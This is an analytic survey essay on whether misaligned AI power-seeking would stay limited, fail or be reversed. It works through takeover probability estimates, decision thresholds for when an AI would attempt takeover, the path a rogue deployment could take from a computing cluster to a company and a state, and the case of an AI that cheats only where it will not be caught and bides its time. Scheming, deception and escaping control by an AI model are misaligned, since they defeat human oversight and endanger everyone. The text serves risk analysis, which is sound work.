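# Would AI power-seeking stay limited, fail or be reversed? The case against total disempowerment and the replies

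## The disputed step from serious harm to permanent disempowerment

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI leads to human extinction or otherwise destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. In one widely discussed scenario, an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. It gathers power, because power helps with almost any goal, and humans never get that power back.

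An AI that steals money or computing time has done serious harm, but it has not taken over the world. Arguments that AI power-seeking would permanently disempower humanity depend on such thefts growing or multiplying until almost no humans have a say in anything important. A person can accept every earlier part of these arguments and still doubt that this would happen.

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, treats the step from serious harm to permanent disempowerment as a separate premise. In the report's terms, a misaligned AI pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers did not intend. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent rather than misaligned. Carlsmith compares misalignment to an employee who steals from the company, as opposed to one who gives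 a poor presentation.

Most misaligned behaviour does not threaten anyone's long-term future. Carlsmith's example is a system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, supplies only town A when it should also supply town B. That could be very bad for town B, but the system is not seeking power, which means trying to gain or keep resources, access or influence that are useful for many different goals. It would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to plan its deliveries, or resisted the engineers who came to take it off the grid. Power-seeking worries people more than ordinary accidents do because the system causing the damage also works against the clean-up, whereas something like radioactive contamination is hard to remove but does not resist removal.

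Permanent disempowerment means that nearly all humans lose control over their collective future and never regain it. They might still be alive, and possibly even comfortable. Carlsmith means a loss that AI systems impose, so it would not count if humanity knowingly chose to share power with AI.

His argument has six premises about the years up to 2070, and he gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. (1) It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power would do for those plans, and beat the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as science or military strategy (65%). (2) There are strong incentives to build them (80%). (3) It is much harder to build such systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy (40%). (4) Some deployed systems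 seek power in those ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%). (5) Some of this power-seeking scales, "in aggregate", to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans (40%). (6) That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%). The product of these probabilities is about 5%.

Premises 5 and 6 are easy to confuse, but premise 5 is a prediction about whether humans would lose power permanently, while premise 6 is largely a value judgment about whether that would ruin the future. Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also separates them. It covers the evidence for misalignment and power-seeking, which Hadshar found "concerning but inconclusive" at a time when there were no public examples of misaligned power-seeking. Even conclusive evidence on both points would not have settled premise 5.

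### From a trillion dollars to everything

The trillion-dollar threshold in premise 4 is lower than it sounds. Carlsmith sets it in 2021 dollars and compares it with Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $160 billion, and Chernobyl, which cost about $770 billion. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 at $16 trillion in the United States alone, and that damage did not cause anyone to lose control of the country. The threshold also applies to the combined damage from every episode, so a long run of thefts and sabotage could reach it without any single disaster on that scale.

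Premise 5 requires something different in kind, a lasting loss of power by nearly all humans. This loss does not have to come from one AI, and no system needs a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees have no power in the world even though no single human or human institution rules it. His argument also does not assume that AI capabilities will increase suddenly, though he thinks that would make things worse.

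He arrives at 40% by weighing reasons for hope against reasons for worry. On the hopeful side, he stresses that a trillion dollars of damage is still far short of the end of human control, especially if AI improves slowly enough for people to react. Power-seeking systems would face constraints, and frightening incidents tend to provoke a response. On the other side, he thinks a world that has already suffered that much damage is in dire shape.

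That second thought depends on what premise 4 already assumes. Carlsmith gave premise 4 a 35% chance of being false, largely because he expected smaller incidents to come first as warnings, and because companies and governments have strong incentives to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. If the damage happens anyway, those protections have probably failed already. So the 40% is the chance of disempowerment in a world that has already proved bad at preventing such damage, not the chance that an arbitrary AI incident ends that way. Carlsmith did not derive the number from a base rate or formal model, and he asks readers to hold all his figures very lightly.

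### What the numbers say about limited outcomes

Carlsmith's 2021 probabilities for his first four premises multiply to 65% × 80% × 40% × 65%, or about a 13.5% chance of power-seeking that does more than a trillion dollars of damage under the conditions he describes. Premise 5 separates the cases that end in permanent disempowerment from those that don't. It also helps to count the cases that premise 4 excludes, where the first three premises hold but the damage never reaches a trillion dollars.

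| If premises 1 to 3 hold (20.8%) | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Damage stays under $1 trillion | 20.8% × 35% | 7.3% |
| Damage passes $1 trillion, no permanent disempowerment | 20.8% × 65% × 60% | 8.1% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 20.8% × 65% × 40% | 5.4% |

On these figures, disempowerment accounts for only about a quarter of the 20.8%, though the top row includes worlds in which the systems never seek power. So someone who argues that AI power-seeking would more likely stop short of disempowerment than reach it agrees with Carlsmith's view, at least as of 2021.

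That ranking is little evidence that the danger is small. A 5.4% chance of disempowerment is serious when everyone's future is at stake. If a critic cuts premise 5 from 40% to 10% and leaves the other premises alone, the limited outcome, at 12.2%, becomes nine times as likely as disempowerment, at 1.4%. But that is still about one chance in 74, a far higher risk of failure than engineers would accept for a bridge. To show that the risk is negligible, a critic has to put premise 5 far below one half or dispute the earlier premises. If all four of those earlier premises came true, however, the chance of disempowerment would rise from 5.4% to 40%.

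These figures are past estimates, not a current forecast. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. He gave no new figures for the separate premises, so we can't tell whether he had changed his mind about the step from harm to disempowerment. If only premise 5 had changed, it would have had to rise from 40% to at least 78%. If premise 5 had stayed at 40%, the first four premises together would have had to rise from 13.5% to at least 26%. Treating premise 1 as certain and changing nothing else gives 20.8% for trillion-dollar power-seeking and 8.3% for disempowerment.

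Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave total probabilities from about 1% to about 40%. He also warned that people estimating a chain of premises often fail to properly imagine that the earlier ones have come true. Forecasters are very prone to that mistake on premise 5, because they must judge what would happen in a world they have just called unlikely.

### Five ways of falling short

"It would not go that far" can mean several things, and they need different evidence.

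- Bounded by aims: the AI takes the extra computing power or money it has a use for, and then stops, although it could take more.
- Bounded by reach: the AI would take more but cannot. It ends up with local power, meaning control confined to one domain, such as a computing cluster, a company or a region.
- Failed: the attempt collapses before the AI gains much. A laboratory notices that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, say, and shuts it down.
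- Reversed: the AI does seize something, and humans take it back and also remove its means of seizing it again. The second half can be much the harder one if copies of the system are running on an unknown number of computers.
- Lasting but shared: humans neither dislodge the AI nor lose everything to it. Carlsmith imagines a system with so many backup copies that only something like shutting down the internet would remove them, or one with weapons that make continued fighting too destructive. He considers such an arrangement possible, but dire and perhaps unstable.

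Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. Proof that an AI had limitless ambitions would refute the claim about aims but not the claim about reach. A failed attempt reveals something about the AI's skill or its opponents' vigilance, but not whether it would have stopped had it succeeded. An AI with modest aims might get what it wanted and keep it forever, in which case its power-seeking would be limited but would neither fail nor be reversed. The claim about reversal also differs from the others because it allows that humans might lose almost everything for a while and denies only that the loss is permanent.

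Because premise 5 concerns power-seeking "in aggregate", some of these claims are harder to defend than they look. Modest aims in most AI systems would not be enough to prevent disempowerment if one capable system had unlimited aims and nothing else held it back. Limits on each system's reach might not be enough either. Many AIs, each confined to a single company or region, might together leave humans with no company or region of their own, so showing that no single AI could take over the world does not refute premise 5.

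A large enough gap in ability between AI and humans would weaken four of the five defences at once, because the AI would reach further, fail less often, be harder to dislodge and have less reason to share. Only the limit on aims does not obviously depend on that gap. The chance that all five fail depends heavily on whether they share a weakness. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each defence has an even chance of holding. If all five are independent, they all fail about 3% of the time. If four of them either all hold or all fail, with even odds, and the fifth is independent, the chance that all five fail is 25%.

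### Degrees of loss of control

Policy documents usually call these matters "loss of control", but they disagree about what the term covers. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to put loss of control on a scale. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios, and kept the 12 concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost. They use cost as a proxy for both severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), which gives three grades.

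Deviation is harm that is small and fairly easy to contain, such as a coding agent wiping a company's database against explicit instructions. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. It starts at about $1.4 billion in damage, a US government threshold for national-level events that the team adjusted for inflation. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the standard case. Eight of the 12 scenarios were Bounded and four were Strict.

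A scenario's score is logarithmic, calculated as 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), so $550 trillion, roughly the team's figure for human extinction, scores 100. The lower edge of Bounded loss of control scores 62. Carlsmith's trillion dollars scores 81, almost exactly halfway between that edge and the top. In dollars, it is about 700 times the lower edge, and the top is 550 times Carlsmith's figure.

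An attempt that fails early would normally be a Deviation. Episodes that are reversed, or that stop at the limits of the AI's reach, belong in the Bounded grade if they cost enough. An episode in which the AI has modest aims could fall in either grade, because the AI could still do great damage while pursuing them. Lasting but shared power doesn't fit the grades well. It would be very persistent and perhaps only moderately severe, but Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for both measures, so no scenario on their chart can be high on one and low on the other. They list such cases as a subject for later research.

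Permanent disempowerment fits the scale even less well. The team left it out of scope as too uncertain, and placed Carlsmith's scenario in the Strict grade by treating it as extinction. But humanity might lose all say over its future while the economy booms, and a scale based on economic loss would then show almost no harm. The verbal definition of the top grade handles this case better than the dollar figures do, because the grade begins where humanity loses all control over its future.

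Stix and colleagues also describe an earlier "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has, or could acquire, enough capability, resources and permissions to cause loss of control once something triggers it, such as misalignment or a malfunction. People may create this state by giving the AI access, or the AI may bring it about. Stix and colleagues expect society to reach this state, and they think loss of control would then very probably follow eventually, since nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction.

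The claim that this will happen "sooner or later" depends on how the risk changes over time. A steady 1% chance each year adds up to 63% over a century, but if the yearly chance starts at 1% and halves every decade, the total never gets much past 18%. They also predict Bounded or Strict loss of control, so even if they are right, their argument gives more support to Carlsmith's premise that power-seeking AI will cause over a trillion dollars in damage than to his premise that it will permanently disempower humanity.

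Their account does show why the matter is hard to settle by observation. Loss of control can be "suspended", meaning that an AI may be accumulating resources although no harm has yet occurred. The people around it may not know whether this is happening or what is preventing the harm. An AI that has taken a little computing power and shows no sign of seeking more could be in that position, or it could have modest aims.

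## The view that a misaligned AI would want only limited power

An AI that has no use for control of the world has no reason to seize it, even if it easily could. People who worry about AI takeover usually reply by appealing to instrumental convergence, the claim that things like resources, survival and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so AIs with very different goals would all pursue them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its best-known form in 2012. If the claim is right, nearly any final goal would give an AI a reason to gather power.

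People who hold the opposing view accept that some misaligned AIs would take extra money or computing time, but they deny that most of those AIs would have any reason to keep going until humans had nothing left.

### Why an AI might need little power

An AI with only short-term goals may have little reason to seek power, because power takes time to get and more time to use. Carlsmith, in a February 2025 essay on when AIs would "go rogue" (seek power in unintended ways), imagines an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Hacking into more computers might help in principle, but the ten minutes could run out first. He sees no strong commercial case for AIs that plan over unlimited periods, and he expects many ordinary tasks to be too short for large-scale power-seeking to be useful. But some customers will want an AI to help a company grow over five years or to manage a retirement portfolio.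 An AI could also develop long-term goals by accident, for example if developers train it to be harmless and it comes to care about preventing harm in the distant future.

A goal may also be too narrow for power to help. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), describes an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would delay the delivery.

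The misbehaviour of recent AI systems looks more like the pursuit of limited aims than a plan for conquest. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes systems that try to look as if they have done a task well, sometimes at the expense of other objectives. It attributes much of this to a jumble of motivations that scored well in training, and expresses doubt that the systems have coherent misaligned goals. Such an AI might break rules to pass a test without caring what happens afterwards. The agents in the 2026 Hugging Face incident might have had similar motives. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, developers could satisfy many such AIs with a modest or trivial amount of resources. Copies of the same AI would not usually work towards a common goal, since each might care only about the score for its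 own task.

Other AIs might always want more resources but value each extra unit less than the one before. These diminishing returns would make them risk-averse. For example, such an AI might prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, suspect that risk aversion is a large part of why so few people attempt world domination, and they want companies to train it into AIs deliberately.

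The economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. A satisficing AI that needs 1,000 processors might stop at 1,000 even if 10,000 would get the job done sooner. An AI that gets diminishing returns from extra processors would still prefer the 10,000, if only slightly, and would take them if they were free.

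### Useful things that are not worth pursuing

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that instrumental convergence runs together claims of very different strength. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, and again in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), separates three of them:

- Goal realization: some things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve.
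- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Predictions of disempowerment depend on the last claim, but most arguments start from the first. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few of the many people who want a salary also want to control the world. Gallow similarly says that being a billionaire would help him, but he won't try to become one because he might fail and he values the time it would take more than the money.

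One reply is that the drawbacks of seeking more power would be tiny for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks are small is already assuming something about the AI's desires. This answer works for the sacrifices the AI would have to make, but not for its chance of failure, which falls as the AI becomes more capable.

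Thorstad's argument depends on the AI having other values that hold it back. He points out that misalignment comes in degrees, and that an AI which slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is technically misaligned. To want takeover, an AI would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or care so much about something else that an achievable amount of it outweighed everything. He doubts that training would go that badly wrong. The known examples mostly involve very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests. He also told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons.

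That test is weak evidence. It suggests that the model understands why the plan is wrong, but an AI can understand morality without acting on it. Thorstad accepts that an AI might lack moral motivation, but says that people who predict disempowerment have to argue for this rather than assume it.

Some researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. In the best-known result, from 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues consider an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. Roughly, they prove that under most ways of assigning the rewards, moves that keep more options open are at least as good as moves that keep fewer. Shutdown is usually a single state the agent can never leave, so most assignments favour avoiding it. As a simplified example, suppose a patient agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. If the rewards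 are random, shutdown is the best state only a quarter of the time.

Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, and that the count depends on how we draw the model. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a closed network of harmless states such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and there are three others, the agent in the simplified example now ends up in Dreamland 97% of the time. Adding harmless states to the model wouldn't make a dangerous AI safe, so counts of this kind are weak evidence about what a real AI would do.

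His last objection is that nobody picks an agent's values at random. There are more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but a decent person's wish to help her isn't a matter of luck. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, partly meet this objection. They accept that training shapes an AI's goals, and ask what follows if the AI learns some goal that fits the rewards it received. Many goals fit, and they can lead to different actions in a new situation, so an incentive to avoid shutdown can still be likely. Thorstad replies that this result, too, is about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, and does not show that an AI would pursue power.

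Gallow asks what we could predict about a rational AI if we knew nothing about its desires. He assigns a random value to every way the world could turn out and works out which choices would then make sense. Between any two options, the AI is equally likely to prefer either. With more options or a series of decisions, three biases appear: towards leaving less to chance, keeping its current desires, and having more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources.

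This result offers limited reassurance, partly because Gallow assigns the values independently. Knowing how much the AI values a world with 1,000 paperclips therefore doesn't help predict how much it values one with 1,001. The goals that companies train into AIs have far more structure. They often favor having more of something, which makes resources useful. And a lack of bias towards takeover doesn't make takeover unlikely. By Gallow's calculation, an AI with random desires and three options has at least a 25% chance of choosing any given option, including one that disempowers humanity. He concludes only that rationality by itself gives weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default.

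Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even the bias towards keeping current desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals. If they are right, an AI with modest goals has no special reason to keep them modest.

### When takeover would be worth attempting

The critics are right that the usefulness of power doesn't alone settle what an AI would do. Its choice also depends on what it would be giving up. Carlsmith, who says his earlier work left this too vague, compares the AI's best rogue option with its best alternative. He considers how satisfied the AI would be if it behaved, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how much it dislikes failing.

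A simple version of this choice ignores the last two. Suppose failure is worth 0 to the AI, successful takeover is worth 1, and benign behaviour is worth *b*. If the chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0, which equals *p*. So the AI attempts takeover only if *p* is greater than *b*.

Suppose an AI can safely hold a millionth of the world's resources if it behaves. If it values resources linearly, so that twice as much is always twice as good, then *b* is one in a million, and it attempts takeover whenever its chance of success is higher than that. If it instead values a share *x* of the world's resources at *x*/(*x* + 0.000001), a millionth is worth 0.5 and the whole world is worth almost exactly 1, so it attempts takeover only if its chance of success is above about 50%.

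| Share the AI can safely hold | Threshold with linear value | Threshold with value *x*/(*x* + 0.000001) |
|---|---|---|
| One part in 100 million | 0.000001% | 1% |
| One part in a million | 0.0001% | 50% |
| One part in 100,000 | 0.001% | 91% |
| One part in 10,000 | 0.01% | 99% |

The last column shows that diminishing returns protect humans only if the AI gets enough of what it wants and expects to keep it. If the AI that values its millionth at 0.5 sees a 60% chance of losing that share, behaving is worth only 0.4 × 0.5, and the threshold falls to about 20%. If it expects to get nothing it values, the threshold is zero, however steeply its returns diminish. A comment on Carlsmith's 2024 essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* suggests that the real situation is close to this last case, because AI and human values would barely overlap and humans would struggle to promise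 the AI a share. Deals that make benign behaviour more attractive are meant to address this problem.

Carlsmith's other two factors can raise the threshold. If failure is worth −0.5 instead of 0, perhaps because humans would then change the AI in ways it hates, the AI that needed a 50% chance of success now needs about 67%. If it dislikes lying and killing so much that even a successful takeover is worth only 0.4, while behaving is worth 0.5, it won't attempt a takeover at any odds.

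Much of this protection disappears if an AI is almost certain to win. Carlsmith points out that an AI with an extreme strategic advantage can ignore the downside of failure, and can probably find some route to power that doesn't violate its scruples. It will then attempt takeover if it prefers the result even slightly to its best alternative. At a 99.9% chance of success, every AI in the table attempts it. A preference for safe bets therefore restrains an AI only while takeover is risky, whereas a limit on its aims restrains it however capable it is. Carlsmith thinks early classic work on AI risk relied heavily on this extreme case, and that without it the argument for takeover is much less clear.

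Thornley and MacAskill show how cautious an AI could be in the less extreme case. Their example is an AI that values *w* dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. This AI would choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the whole universe, since 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)) is just over 0.5. They argue that reasoning would not lead the AI to abandon this odd preference, because the preference is consistent and nobody could use it to exploit the AI through a series of bad trades. Getting richer would not make the AI less cautious.

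But more risk aversion isn't always better. If the AI were 100 times as risk-averse, it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of getting $394 honestly. An AI can therefore be too risk-averse to attempt takeover and still repeatedly steal small amounts.

It is also hard to know whether an AI would stay this cautious if it could take over, because developers can't safely give it that chance as a test. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to avoid risk when the stakes were low. Thornley and MacAskill report that this risk aversion carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomical stakes. That is encouraging, but a small model choosing between gambles in a test is very different from a powerful AI with a real chance to escape human control.

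Good behaviour also doesn't prove that an AI has modest aims, because the AI may be waiting for a better chance to take over. An AI with a 10% chance of success today and a 60% chance next year might behave perfectly in the meantime. The simple rule leaves out this possibility because it only compares attempting takeover now with never attempting it.

### Modest goals that still call for power

Bostrom replies that an AI with limited goals might still seek power to make sure it has achieved them. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. After making them, it could always become slightly more certain that there are ten, and since it has no other goal, checking again is always better than stopping. So it might turn most of the world's resources into equipment for counting paperclips.

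The strength of Bostrom's argument depends on what the AI would lose if a takeover attempt failed. Suppose the AI is 99.9% sure that it has the ten paperclips it wants. Takeover can raise that probability by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the AI would lose the paperclips by failing, it should try only if it is more than 99.9% likely to succeed. If it would lose nothing, even a small chance of success is worth taking. The argument is therefore strong for an AI that can seize resources safely, and much weaker for one that humans could punish. A second goal that competes for the AI's time or resources could also lead it to stop checking whether it has the paperclips.

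Stuart Armstrong (2011) argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that satisficing isn't a safe way around this problem, even though a satisficer doesn't need certainty. His satisficer's target is an expected nine paperclips, which it meets if, for example, it is 90% sure that it has made ten. A maximiser, which always picks the option with the highest expected value, would do at least as well. If the AI can rewrite its own code, turning itself into a maximiser may be easier than working out a detailed plan.

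One of his commenters gave an example. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, goes on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine, or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so her expected prize before the toss is 8.5, which misses her target. If she first became a maximiser, she would refuse the nine and get ten, so her expected prize would be nine, which meets her target.

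The example is contrived, and a satisficer that can already reach its target has no need to change. It might even prefer to make a small request, since an attempt at takeover would provoke opposition. But Armstrong does show that if a harmless plan and a catastrophic plan both reach the target, the definition of a satisficer doesn't require the AI to choose the harmless one.

Another commenter suggested an AI that values only its first nine paperclips. That AI would turn down a minuscule chance of a gigantic number of paperclips, which Armstrong's satisficer might accept, but it would still want to be as sure as possible of getting its nine, so Bostrom's worry still applies. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes attempts to build agents that aim to make the expected value of some quantity equal a target, so overshooting counts as missing.

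An AI may also want security because it distrusts the people in charge of it, which is a better reason than an obsession with counting. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* discusses a scenario by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an AI called Alex wants things that take few resources to provide, such as high reward and its own continued existence. Alex cheats to get more reward, and its developers punish the cheating they catch. This teaches Alex to cheat only where they won't notice. Eventually it is confident enough to take permanent control, although its wants were always modest.

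Redwood Research thinks that giving such an AI what it wants could keep it from attempting takeover. If the AI reliably gets 99% of what it wants by behaving, it should attempt takeover only if its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep their promise. That threshold is 99% if the AI trusts the developers completely, and about 40% if its confidence is 40%. Modest aims therefore make takeover avoidable only if humans meet those aims and the AI believes they will continue to. Redwood Research does not expect this approach to hold back AIs that are vastly more powerful than humanity.

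### One unlimited aim may be enough

Thorstad expects AIs to be restrained partly because they will have several goals, as people do. But one of those goals might be unlimited. Suppose an AI gives 90% of its weight to the value *x*/(*x* + 0.000001) and 10% to linear value. With a safe millionth of the world's resources, its threshold is 45%, only slightly below the 50% it would have without the linear part. A larger safe share raises the threshold towards 90%, but not much above that unless the AI already holds a sizeable part of the world.

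So a small amount of ambition does not have to dominate the AI's decisions, provided the AI would lose everything if a takeover failed. If it would keep its safe share even after failing, any chance of success is worth taking. Redwood Research similarly worries that satisfying an AI's easily satisfied desires may leave the ambitious ones driving its behavior, but adds that the easily satisfied desires would still make the AI afraid of getting caught.

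The same problem arises across many AIs. If companies train 300 different models and each has an independent 1% chance of having unlimited aims, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. Arguments that most AIs would want little power can't rule this out, just as dictators have arisen even though most people have no wish to rule the world.

An AI with unlimited aims may still be unable to take over. If it values resources linearly, it may try even when it is very unlikely to succeed, and most such attempts would fail. The other 299 models might also help to stop it, but how much safety they provide depends on how similar the models are. Carlsmith notes that copies of one model are likely to be aligned or misaligned together, and that the same may be partly true of models from different companies that use similar training methods. This makes the 300 models less like independent draws,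 which lowers the chance that at least one has unlimited aims, but if one does, many of the others probably do too.

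## The view that a misaligned AI could not extend its power beyond a local domain

A misaligned AI could want to control the world but lack the means to do it. It would start with some processors and the accounts and tools its developers had given it, and their engineers could cut it off. People who expect its power to stay local think that every step outward would require something it lacked and expose it to new opponents.

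Carlsmith takes this view seriously, though he doesn't think it settles the matter. He names eleven factors that would affect how far an AI's attempt to gain power got: its ability to improve itself, secrecy, hacking, computing power, money, automated infrastructure, human labour, social influence, new technology, coordination between copies, and destructive capacity. In each case, the AI's ability has to be judged against the opposition's. For example, a system that is superb at hacking by today's standards can still fail against the security software of its own time.

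### From a computing cluster to the world

In a rogue deployment, copies of an AI run without their developer's permission or oversight. While the deployment is confined to a single computing cluster, the AI mainly needs processors and secrecy. More processors let it run more copies of itself, or run them faster, for as long as nobody notices the missing capacity. Engineers and security staff can resist by revoking its access. Making itself smarter is harder than making copies, because if training the AI took an enormous amount of computing power, training a better version might take even more.

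To take over a company, the AI also needs money and human cooperation. It could steal or earn money, and it could get people to work for it by paying, persuading, deceiving or threatening them. But managers, auditors and banks each see part of what a company does, and employees can refuse strange instructions or report them.

Some physical parts of an economy take years to build. A chip factory, for example, costs billions of dollars and depends on equipment, electricity and skilled workers from many other firms. Competitors, suppliers and regulators would all have chances to notice and obstruct an AI that was buying up such things. Carlsmith points out, however, that an AI could gain a lot of power peacefully, by selling goods and services that people want. Many of the people best placed to resist it would then have less reason to, because they would be satisfied customers.

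Controlling a state takes either force or obedience. If an AI ran a third of a country's factories, police and soldiers could still seize them. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. A US president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate, and a cleverer person without that office cannot give the same orders.

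To control the world, the AI would have to overcome many states at once, some of which have nuclear weapons and many of which would have capable AIs of their own. Carlsmith sees advantages on both sides. An AI might have no "return address" for retaliation, and a biological weapon would not make it ill. Humans have the advantage that they built the world's infrastructure for their own use.

An AI would not have to go through these stages in order. One that could make a biological weapon might threaten several governments without first running a company, so access to destructive technology may matter more than money or territory. But frightening a government does not give the AI control of the country's factories or make its citizens obey, so the AI could cause terrible harm and still control little.

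### High capability and actual power

Carlsmith cites the engineer Eric Drexler's 2019 distinction between "supercapabilities" and "superpowers". A supercapability is the ability to do something far better than humans can. It becomes a superpower only if others lack anything comparable. If every bank has superhuman security software, an AI with superhuman hacking skills may get no further than a good human hacker does now.

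Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) build a broader case on a similar idea in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they divide the path to loss of control into two steps. Greater capability has to bring greater power, and the AI then has to use that power against human interests. People who worry about superintelligence often see little hope of blocking the first step, so they work on preventing misalignment instead. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of alignment and would rather stop capable systems from gaining much power.

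Many of the controls that would confine an AI to a local domain are ordinary engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets access only to what its task requires, so a scheduling system cannot make payments, however capable it is. Circuit breakers stop a system when it crosses a preset limit, and designers can make its actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to adopt such controls largely because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. In their main example, the self-driving car company Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than its rival Waymo, had a worse safety record, lost its licence and fell behind.

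Narayanan and Kapoor also think comparing an AI with an unaided human is misleading, because the people defending a bank or a power grid would have AI too. They think few real-world tasks are like chess, where a human with a chess program can do little better than play the program's moves. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

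*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that these predictions are failing or soon will. The forecasting prediction has at least become less certain. AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, in September 2026. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a statistical tie between a team of the ten best bots and ten professional forecasters, who had led by 20 points per question in spring 2025. The trend is against the prediction, though a tie is not a clear win for AI.

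Persuasion is harder to judge. Hackenburg and colleagues found in June 2026 that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This doesn't show that an AI could talk a guard into opening a door, because people often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had already said of an earlier test.

Their 2025 essay also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs a separate analysis. This omission doesn't affect their claims about companies, but it is a large gap if we apply their argument to states, where weapons matter most.

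They also argue that society adopts new technology slowly, because companies have to build products and reorganise their work. This limits how much of the economy an AI could run in the near future. But they acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that slow adoption does not slow down an attacker. Safety from attack depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can absorb the damage.

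After the AI break-outs of 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that AI agents could plausibly tip the balance in cybersecurity towards attackers. They admitted that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to what could go wrong during a model's development and testing. They remain cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with capabilities if companies and governments invest in it. The forecasting group AI Futures Project disagrees. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that control without alignment is enough and that advanced AI will spread slowly.

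### Decisive strategic advantage

To have a decisive strategic advantage, an AI would need to be stronger than all its opponents combined. An AI that was ahead of each of its rivals in every field could still lose to a coalition of them.

The lead also has to last long enough to be useful. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 but lost it in 1949, without having used it to rule the world. It had few bombs at first and could not count on a quick victory over the Soviet Union.

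The advantage an AI gets from a head start depends on how fast capabilities are growing. If they double every year, an AI that is three months ahead is only about 19% more capable than its nearest rival. If they double every month, it is eight times as capable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI evaluation group METR, measured the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AIs complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubles about every 3.6 months, so an AI with a three-month lead could complete tasks about 1.8 times as long at the same success rate.

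Being able to do tasks 1.8 times as long would not let an AI defeat the rest of the world. The factor would be larger if AIs shortened the doubling time by speeding up AI research, and smaller if rivals copied the leader. Kapoor and Narayanan think adversaries, especially states, can match the most advanced capabilities within months. If they are right, a decisive strategic advantage would be hard to keep, but more actors would also have dangerous capabilities.

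### Many local failures at once

Humans could also lose control to many AIs at once. If 100 misaligned AIs each ran 0.9% of the world economy, none would come close to dominating the others, but humans would be left with only 10%.

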